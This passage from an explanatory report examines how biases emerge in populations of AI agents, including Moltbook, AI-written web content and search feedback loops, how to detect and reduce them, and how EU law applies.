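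The exact shares are less reliable. An agent that checks in on a fixed schedule and posts at random checks will score below 1, but a change of schedule can raise its score above 1. Moltbook's instructions changed on 5 February from a check every few hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check, with ten gaps of four hours followed by 30 gaps of half an hour, would score 1.1, so the method would classify it as human-influenced even if no human had intervened.

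Those instructions are a powerful common cause of the agents' behavior. Agents regularly download a checklist from Moltbook and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to see what happened when it changed. After the site limited what new agents could do, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4. Posts per day fell by 48% after a redesign added an instruction not to post just because time had passed. General advice to upvote good posts had little visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. Much else on the site was changing during these before-and-after comparisons, but the first-day drop is too large to dismiss.

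An incidental choice can influence a whole population of agents. Every example post in the archived files used the community called "general", and 63% of posts went there. As in the Grok audit, the pattern came from text that many separate requests had in common.

Owners also give their agents individual instructions. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and changed one part of the set-up at a time. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words across different personality files, and from 92 to 216 words across different models with the same default files. But the 9-word average came from an agent instructed to speak rarely. Each setting had only one agent, so the experiment did not measure how much identical agents would have differed.

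The models' contribution is the hardest to isolate. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary to their models, because these traits persisted through every change in the site's instructions. But outsiders can't see which model an agent uses, and communities may look alike because the same agents post in them. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that 34% of Moltbook agents in five communities posted in more than one of them, compared with 0.5% of people in the matching Reddit communities. When they considered only agents that posted in one community, Moltbook's communities were at least as distinct in topic as Reddit's.

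### Supply and exposure

Outside Moltbook, AI-generated content appears alongside human work. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that AI wrote most of the text in 49.9% of articles published in the first quarter of 2026. That share rose quickly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 but has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

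The estimate averages three AI-text detectors. They wrongly flagged as AI-written 1.4 to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote, and missed 0.1 to 2% of articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. If those error rates hold for the whole sample, correcting for them changes the estimate only slightly, to 49.6%. But Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that people had revised. The detectors might also do worse on text from other models or text altered to avoid detection.

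False alarms inflate the measured share of machine text more when such text is less common. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gives a false-alarm rate of 4.2% for the detector in Graphite's earlier research. At that rate, a measured share of 14% would mean a true share of about 10%.

Counts of published articles give unread pages the same weight as widely read ones. In 2025, Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* classified only 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search as machine-made, and 18% of those cited by the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* puts the machine-made share of ChatGPT's cited sources much higher, at 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

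The 2025 and 2026 figures don't establish a trend, because the studies may have used different questions and methods. The rise between January and June is more informative, since it comes from repeating the same questions. Most of these questions compared products, brands or places, and marketers try hardest to influence the answers to such questions. In June, the share was 45.8% for comparison questions and 27.5% for more general ones. Graphite treated text that its detector labelled "Mixed" as machine-made and counted each web address once, however often ChatGPT cited it.

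The contrast is sharper in music. The streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, meaning they did not come from genuine listeners. If that proportion still held, genuine listeners' streams of AI tracks would make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

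This may not mean that listeners reject AI music. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which lowers their exposure. New uploads also compete with decades of older recordings. Suppose this year's uploads receive 10% of all streams and half of those uploads are AI-generated. AI tracks would then get only 5% of streams even if listeners had no preference. A fairer comparison would use AI tracks' share of the streams that go to recent uploads.

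Which share matters depends on the mechanism. For models trained on web archives, the share of supply matters more, although developers filter what they collect. Effects on people's beliefs depend on what they see. For AI assistants, the relevant share is among the pages they retrieve. The near match between 43% of ChatGPT's sources and 50% of new articles doesn't show whether ChatGPT has a source bias, because its sources also include older pages. Testing for that bias would require the full list of pages it could have cited for each question.

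### A loop in AI search

Graphite also simulated what might happen as assistants retrieve more machine-made pages. In one version, a model answered a question ten times using real web pages as references. A program then turned one answer into an article, replaced one of the references with it and asked the question again. Across three versions, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%. The answers did not converge in this way when no such articles were added.

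The loop removed variety, but which answers survived was unpredictable. When Graphite repeated the simulation with a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a video site, different names survived each time. The models cited articles based on their own answers more than other references, even after Graphite accounted for quality. This need not conflict with the evidence that models don't favour their own product descriptions, because an article based on a model's answer also repeats content the model was already likely to produce.

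The real-world figure of 42.7% doesn't show that this loop is under way, because it counts text by any model, whatever that text was based on. In the simulation, the assistant has to find an article made from its own answer to the same question, and nobody else publishes anything new. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out that Graphite has a stake in the subject because it advises companies on their visibility in AI search. The academic version, *RAG Collapse* (2026), leaves open whether countermeasures could prevent the collapse.

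### Echo chambers without a recommender

Other simulations use language models to represent people. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal platform whose users were language models with profiles drawn from an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another. The platform did not recommend posts based on each user's tastes, but it made widely reposted posts more visible.

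Three familiar problems appeared anyway. Users mostly followed others from their own political side, a small elite received most of the attention, and more partisan users had somewhat more influence. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to a feedback loop between reposting and following. A repost spreads a message and introduces its author to potential followers. If people repost what provokes them, provocative authors gain followers, and their next posts start with a larger audience.

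They then tried six remedies, with modest or mixed results. A chronological feed made attention much more equal but amplified extreme content. Promoting posts that might appeal across political divides weakened the link between partisanship and engagement but made attention less equal. Showing users more posts from the other side had little effect. The other remedies, such as hiding follower counts, did not solve the problems either.

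The simulation shows that these patterns can arise among such agents without a personalised recommender, but not that the same loop causes them on real platforms. Much simpler models without language also produce unequal attention, and a model told that it is a committed Republican may follow other Republicans because it is reproducing a stereotype. Moltbook only partly matches the simulation. Attention there is very unequal, but Li, Li and Zhou found that the most influential agents changed from day to day instead of forming a lasting elite.

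### Language models as stand-ins for people

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those of real respondents, but individual ratings varied less, and the relationships between people's characteristics and their ratings often differed from those in the real data. The results also changed when the prompt was reworded slightly or when the same prompt was repeated three months later.

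A simulation whose agents vary too little can get a collective outcome backwards even if their average is right. In a classic 1978 example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts alone, the second follows, and eventually everyone joins. A simulation that gave everyone the average threshold of 49.5 would predict no riot, because nobody would start.

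A language model's training data may also include descriptions of the effect being studied, which is the concern in the data-leakage dispute over the naming game. A simulation can look convincing without being accurate. In a separate 2025 review of simulations that use language models, Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies relied on loose checks, such as whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable.

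These objections are weaker when a study is about the models themselves. The agents in the naming game and the road experiment don't represent people, so any difference from human behaviour is a finding rather than an error. Their sensitivity to wording is also worth measuring, since agents in use have prompts too. The objections apply fully when a study draws conclusions about human readers, voters or customers from simulated ones, as *Moloch's Bargain* mostly does.

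It remains unclear whether the agents in experiments resemble the ones in use. Goyal and colleagues point out that simulations typically fix the model, the prompts and who talks to whom, and leave out independent owners with conflicting aims. Studies of Moltbook include these features but cannot control them, so neither kind of study can replace the other.

### Which mechanisms have evidence from the field?

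The table sorts the main mechanisms by the strongest evidence for each. "Field" means real platforms or their users, and "laboratory" includes simulations that run real models.

| Mechanism | Strongest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking changes what people see | Field: randomized experiments on feeds | Effects on attitudes are small or uncertain, and no experiment changed the whole loop |
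| A shared instruction steers many agents | Field: changes in Moltbook's checklist | Other changes happened at the same time |
| Similar agents gather in the same communities | Field: correlations on Moltbook | Agents' private instructions are hidden |
| People contribute less once AI can answer | Field: activity on question-and-answer sites | Researchers disagree about how much AI caused |
| Agents form biased conventions or follow majorities | Laboratory | Moltbook offers little sign of mutual influence |
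| Rewriting pages makes rank a poorer guide to quality | Laboratory | Nobody has tracked rank and quality in real AI search |
| Retrieving its own output narrows a model's answers | Laboratory | Real assistants may rarely retrieve such pages |
| Repeated training on model output removes rare content | Laboratory: small models | Developers rarely disclose their full training data |
| Competition pushes producers into one genre | Theory | Producers' costs are unknown |
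| Accurate AI advice erodes general knowledge | Theory | Nobody has estimated how strongly effort responds |

Real producers already behave as some of the laboratory studies assume. Axios reports that companies publish flattering rankings of their own products and pay Reddit users to mention them, hoping to be cited by AI systems. This confirms that producers have an incentive to compete for AI citations, but it doesn't show that the ranking loses value as it did in Gao and colleagues' simulation.

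## How can a collective bias be detected, traced to a cause and reduced?

To detect a collective bias, a researcher has to compare what a population of agents does with what its members would do alone. Flint and colleagues did this for the naming game, and the same steps work when agents choose sources or products instead of words.

Suppose a news service runs 50 AI agents. Each recommends one of two background articles, A or B, and can see what the others recommend. Readers mostly get A, and the operator wants to know why.

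### Testing a population

The operator should state the reference distribution before looking at the results. If independent reviewers judge articles A and B equally good, the reference is 50% for each. If they judge A better, a lead for A may be the right outcome.

The choice of measure can also affect the result. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of agents wrote research proposals on 20 topics. In the main results, which pool all the topics, agents playing first-year PhD students produced more varied proposals than agents playing senior researchers. In a further experiment that measured variety within each topic, the agents playing senior researchers produced more varied proposals.

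Next, the operator has each agent make the choice alone many times, with nothing in its memory and the articles in random order. Suppose A gets 54% of 2,000 answers. It's also worth giving single agents invented histories, because Llama 3.1's unequal treatment of two letters in the naming game only became clear after a few meetings.

The operator then runs the whole population many times and at several sizes, because a bias can appear or reverse as a group grows. Suppose that across 200 runs with 50 agents each, an average of 78% of agents choose A. If the agents in nearly every run end in agreement, the sample is effectively 200 observations rather than 10,000, and the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With only 20 runs, it would be about 18 points.

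Finally, controls remove one link at a time.

| Condition | Share recommending A |
|---|---|
| Reference | 50% |
| One agent with no history | 54% |
| One agent over many rounds, seeing only its own earlier choices | 57% |
| Fifty agents, each seeing a random, even mix of recommendations | 58% |
| Fifty agents, each seeing the others' real recommendations | 78% |
| The same, with half the agents on a second model | 66% |

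The total skew splits into individual bias and what the group adds:

78 − 50 = (54 − 50) + (78 − 54), or 28 = 4 + 24.

The controls show that repetition accounts for three of the 24 points and reading any recommendations at all for one. The other 20 appear only when agents respond to the group's real choices. The result with two models should be compared with its own baseline. If the second model chooses A 50% of the time when alone, the average individual share in the mixed group is 52%, so the group adds 14 points instead of 24.

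Interaction might not produce the 20 points without a small individual bias to amplify. The operator can check by cancelling that bias. Adding a constant to the model's score for one option, as Okawa did, could bring the individual share of A down from 54% to 50%. If the population then also averages 50%, its agents were amplifying an existing preference. If it still favours A, interaction can create a bias even when individual agents have none.

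If part of the system adapts, such as a recommender that retrains, the matching control freezes that part. A control with random targets, which Gao and colleagues used for rewritten pages, keeps the adaptation but removes its link to success. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) compares each simulated run with one that has the same users, items, recommender and random seed but lacks the influence under study. This pairing removes much of the variation due to chance.

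The results of a test on one model may also reflect that model more than the process. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that the same discussion procedure produced consensus with some models and lasting or growing division with others. A general conclusion therefore requires repeating the whole test with other models.

### Separating bias from conformity in existing records

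An operator that can't rerun a population may still have records of how its choices changed from round to round. Okawa used such records to estimate individual bias and conformity separately. In the simplified equation for Okawa's debates, m is one option's lead, c the pull of the other agents, b the individual bias and T the noise. Rearranging it gives

atanh(m′) = (c/T) × m + b/T,

where m′ is the lead in the next round and atanh is the inverse of tanh. Plotting atanh(m′) against m should give a straight line whose slope measures conformity and whose intercept measures individual bias.

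For example, suppose evenly split groups move to 52.5% for A on average, and groups that start at 60% for A move to 71%. A's lead grows from 0 to 0.05 in the first case and from 0.2 to 0.42 in the second. The intercept is then about 0.05 and the slope about 2, so these agents have a slight bias and strong conformity.

When Okawa fitted the equation to choices between a woman and a man for a role, the Llama models had almost no individual bias but did conform. DeepSeek's model conformed most, while the GPT models tended to move against the majority. The method works poorly once a group is nearly unanimous, because many combinations of bias and conformity predict the same outcome. It also assumes that nothing outside the group changes the agents' choices.

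### Why the cause is hard to find

Someone who reads all 50 agents' logs may find nothing wrong, because each decision is defensible and the bias is visible only in the combined recommendations. A typical agent saw that 35 of the other 49 had recommended A, had no reason to think B was better, and recommended A too.

The effects can also take a long time to appear. If developers train a new model on last year's web pages, the choices that started a skew may be more than a year old by the time anyone notices it, and the agents that made those choices may no longer be in use.

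A population can also move towards AI output for other reasons. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what language models later predicted (a correlation of 0.20). But both were also moving towards the truth, and after Spiro allowed for this, the models' remaining influence was indistinguishable from zero. The study doesn't rule out an influence, because it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

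Outsiders usually lack the data for these tests. Researchers studying Moltbook could not see which models or private instructions the agents used. Outsiders also can't change the ranking a platform shows its users. They can send the same request to a system many times, as in the audit of Grok's explanations, but this measures bias in one component, not how that bias spreads. Simulations don't need this access, but Lee and colleagues point out that causes become harder to isolate as a simulated society becomes more complex.

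### Mixing models

Running agents on different models should help because errors that the models don't share partly cancel, and because a group whose members respond differently to a majority changes less sharply as a whole. In Okawa's mixed groups of three, one option's final share ranged from 25% to 60% as the added bias varied, compared with about 15% to 75% in groups of identical agents.

The benefit is smaller when one model is much stronger than the rest. In one experiment in *Who Is the Influencer?*, 12 agents ran on a larger model and 12 on a smaller one from the same family. Each model was assigned a different meaningless label, which its agents had in memory at the start. The larger model's label won 67% to 83% of runs in the four families tested. With three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, which is close to even. Matching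 the models' strength made the winner less predictable, but each group that reached consensus still settled on a single label.

Mixing models does not remove a bias they all share. Spiro found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all overestimated how often the answer to a forecasting question would be "yes", by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 percentage points on average. Averaging the three gives an overestimate of 11.0 points, which is worse than using Claude alone. The unpredictability of individual events inflates the correlation between the models' errors, but it has little effect on these averages because it mostly cancels out over 568 questions.

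Shared leanings are common in open-ended tasks too. Parikh compared 87 models from major developers with 18 others, including small models and ones tuned to play a persona. The two groups had the same most common answer in 82 of 96 categories. Even models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that 245 of 253 pairs of models gave answers more alike than people's.

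Adding a specialised model may reduce collective bias more than adding another general one. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) measured how often models brought up different topics and found that ClimateGPT, a specialised climate model, stayed closest to models without assistant training, though it still suppressed some topics. An operator that mixes models has to pay for and test each one, and a weaker model may lower quality.

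### Hiding or delaying what others chose

A small early lead can't grow through imitation if later agents don't see it. Lee and colleagues suggest that when agents in a prediction market follow early signals, the market could delay showing the agents' combined position, but they have not tested this. The best evidence comes from MusicLab, an experiment with people, in which songs' success was more equal and more predictable when listeners could not see how often others had downloaded each song.

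Limiting how many other agents' choices each agent sees should have a similar effect. In Okawa's theory, the pull of the group is proportional to the number of agents each one can see. If each agent in the earlier example (b = 0.05, c/T = 2) saw only 40% as many others, c/T would fall to 0.8 and the share choosing one option would settle at about 61% instead of 98%. Okawa's experiments also found weaker consensus with fewer connections. But the effect would be smaller if agents respond to the proportion they see rather than the number, as De Marzo and colleagues' finding that longer lists weaken conformity suggests they may.

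Delaying discussion can also reduce the variety of ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compared groups of three agents that spoke in turn from the start with groups whose members first wrote alone. For each topic, it took one proposal from each of 50 groups and measured variety as the effective number of different ideas among them. Writing alone first reduced this number from 3.13 to 2.67 when the agents played senior researchers, and hardly changed it (2.24 to 2.20) when they played students. One possible reason is that agents writing alone fall back on their model's usual ideas, so separate groups start with the same ones. The group's leader also joined the discussion at a different point in the two procedures, so writing alone may not be the only cause.

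Hiding useful information has a downside. In the road experiment, seeing the previous day's travel times shortened the agents' trips. Hiding popularity may also not be enough on a social platform, since removing follower counts did not solve the problems in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation.

### Randomizing some exposure

Random placement gives items without an early lead a chance to be seen, but a small amount of it changes little by itself. In the earlier example with two equally good items, shuffling the order for 20% of users would cut the leader's share of new clicks only from 63.5% to 60.8%.

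The larger benefit of shuffling is that clicks on shuffled lists don't favour whichever item was already ahead, so the platform can use them to estimate each item's appeal and rank by that estimate. If a ranked list gets a click from 10% of users and a shuffled one from 6%, the platform loses 2% of its clicks by shuffling for 5% of users. But new or rarely viewed items would take a long time to collect enough clicks from such a small group.

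Li and colleagues' simulation, based on Last.fm data, shows that the effect of a coordinated campaign can depend heavily on the ranking rule. The coordinated accounts promoted 40 of 1,000 items. When the recommender ranked by popularity, these items' share of ordinary users' recommendations was 47 percentage points higher than in matched runs without the campaign. When it recommended at random, the campaign made practically no difference. Random recommendation is a control rather than a practical remedy, because it would make the recommender useless.

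### Changing what earns visibility

The same simulation tested several changes to the ranking. Penalising items promoted by accounts that acted at the same time reduced the campaign's reach in all six combinations of dataset and recommender, but the simulation assumed the platform could detect this synchronization perfectly. Lowering the scores of popular items had inconsistent effects. Making lists more diverse often had no effect or helped the campaign, probably because the change displaced competing items without lowering the promoted items' scores.

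These results concern deliberate campaigns and may not carry over to independent agents. A penalty on synchronization would miss publishers who rewrite pages at different times, and it might affect Moltbook agents that follow the same checklist even though nobody organized a campaign. A new ranking rule can also cause new problems, as the chronological feed did in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. Producers will also have a reason to optimize for whatever the rule rewards.

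A platform can reward neglected kinds of content with money as well as visibility, but at realistic commissions it would lose money on Chaimanowong's bonus. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) warn in *From Competition to Collaboration* that when AI companies pay question-and-answer forums, volunteers may stop contributing if they feel that others are profiting from their unpaid work. They also warn that a forum that depends on a company's money may start to serve the company's interests.

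One proposal is an exchange without payment between an AI company and a forum. The company submits questions that its model handles badly, and the forum publishes the ones that suit its members. The company can then learn from the answers, and the forum gains activity. In simulations with Stack Exchange data, the company obtained 51% to 63% of the benefit it could have had if both sides had shared all their information, and the forum obtained 58% to 70%.

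The measures of benefit are rough. Fono and colleagues used a model's uncertainty about a question's opening words to represent what the company could learn, and page views to represent the benefit to the forum. The questions most useful to the model were often not the ones that attracted views. The simulation also can't show whether volunteers would be willing to answer questions from an AI company.

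### Labelling and filtering machine-made content

Labels on machine-made text let developers filter it out of training data or limit its share, which helps them keep real data in every round of training. Labels also let search systems check how much of the text they retrieve is machine-made. Watermarking is one way to label text. It slightly changes the model's choice of words to create a statistical pattern that a detector can recognise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark Claude's text and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

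No filter will catch all machine-made text. Suppose half of all new text is machine-made, and a filter removes 80% of the machine-made text and 2% of the human text. About 17% of what remains is then machine-made. Much of that would probably be paraphrased or come from models that don't mark their output. Filtering also discards useful synthetic data, and it can't remove ideas that people have picked up from AI and written in their own words.

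### Who is responsible?

Suppose 1,000 publishers each rewrite a page accurately, and together their rewrites make a page's rank a poorer guide to its quality. None of them lied, and the outcome would be practically the same if any single publisher had stopped. Blame normally requires that somebody did something wrong or could have foreseen the harm, and perhaps nobody did in this case.

It is more useful to ask who can detect the bias and change the system. City air can be unhealthy even when every car meets its emission limit, so someone has to measure the air as well as the cars. Likewise, someone has to measure the agents' combined effect as well as check each agent. Darius and colleagues also hold that effects have to be judged at the level of the whole system.

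The case for such a duty is strongest for platforms, because they control the ranking, hold the records and can run controlled experiments. Lee and colleagues also suggest that platforms audit agents as a group. Developers supply one model to many customers, so they could test it in groups of several sizes and publish the results. Deployers know their agents' instructions and could keep logs and tell platforms which model each agent uses.

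The main objection is that any such duty needs a reference distribution, and a regulator that decided the correct share of each political view would gain dangerous control over public debate. A duty to measure outcomes against several stated references and publish the results would avoid most of this danger, because it would not require a particular outcome. Testing at many group sizes could still be too expensive for small platforms. When models learn from one another's output on the open web, no single platform oversees the process.

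### What EU law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to imposing such a duty. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year and take reasonable measures against them. The first services have had to comply since August 2023. The risks include harm to civic discourse, elections and freedom of information, and companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute. The harm doesn't have to be intentional, so a serious collective bias on one platform could qualify. These duties apply to an AI assistant only if the European Commission designates it, or its search function, as one of these services.

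However, each company assesses only its own service. When a significant risk concerns several large services, Article 45 lets the Commission invite the companies to draw up a code of conduct. Regulators also publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data from these services to study systemic risks, and the procedure for access to non-public data has operated since October 2025. This improves outside access, but only for the largest services.

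The EU's AI Act covers many more companies. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of labelling duties for both providers and deployers. *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (iMagazine, 2026) gives 2 December as the start of the duty to mark content technically. The later date probably reflects a transition period that the Commission had proposed for systems already on the market.

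These rules address where content comes from, not its combined effect. The marking duty also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's text or its meaning. An AI editor that slightly shifts the opinion in each post might qualify, although repeated edits could shift opinion across a network.

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Uuk reports that the EU's AI Office discussed this in July with companies that had signed the accompanying code of practice, and explained that their monitoring can include studying how a model is used and behaves after release. This might reveal effects that earlier tests missed, but each developer would be studying its own model. If five companies' assistants all passed over the same accurate page, each company could meet its duties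 under both laws without comparing its assistant's choices with the others'.
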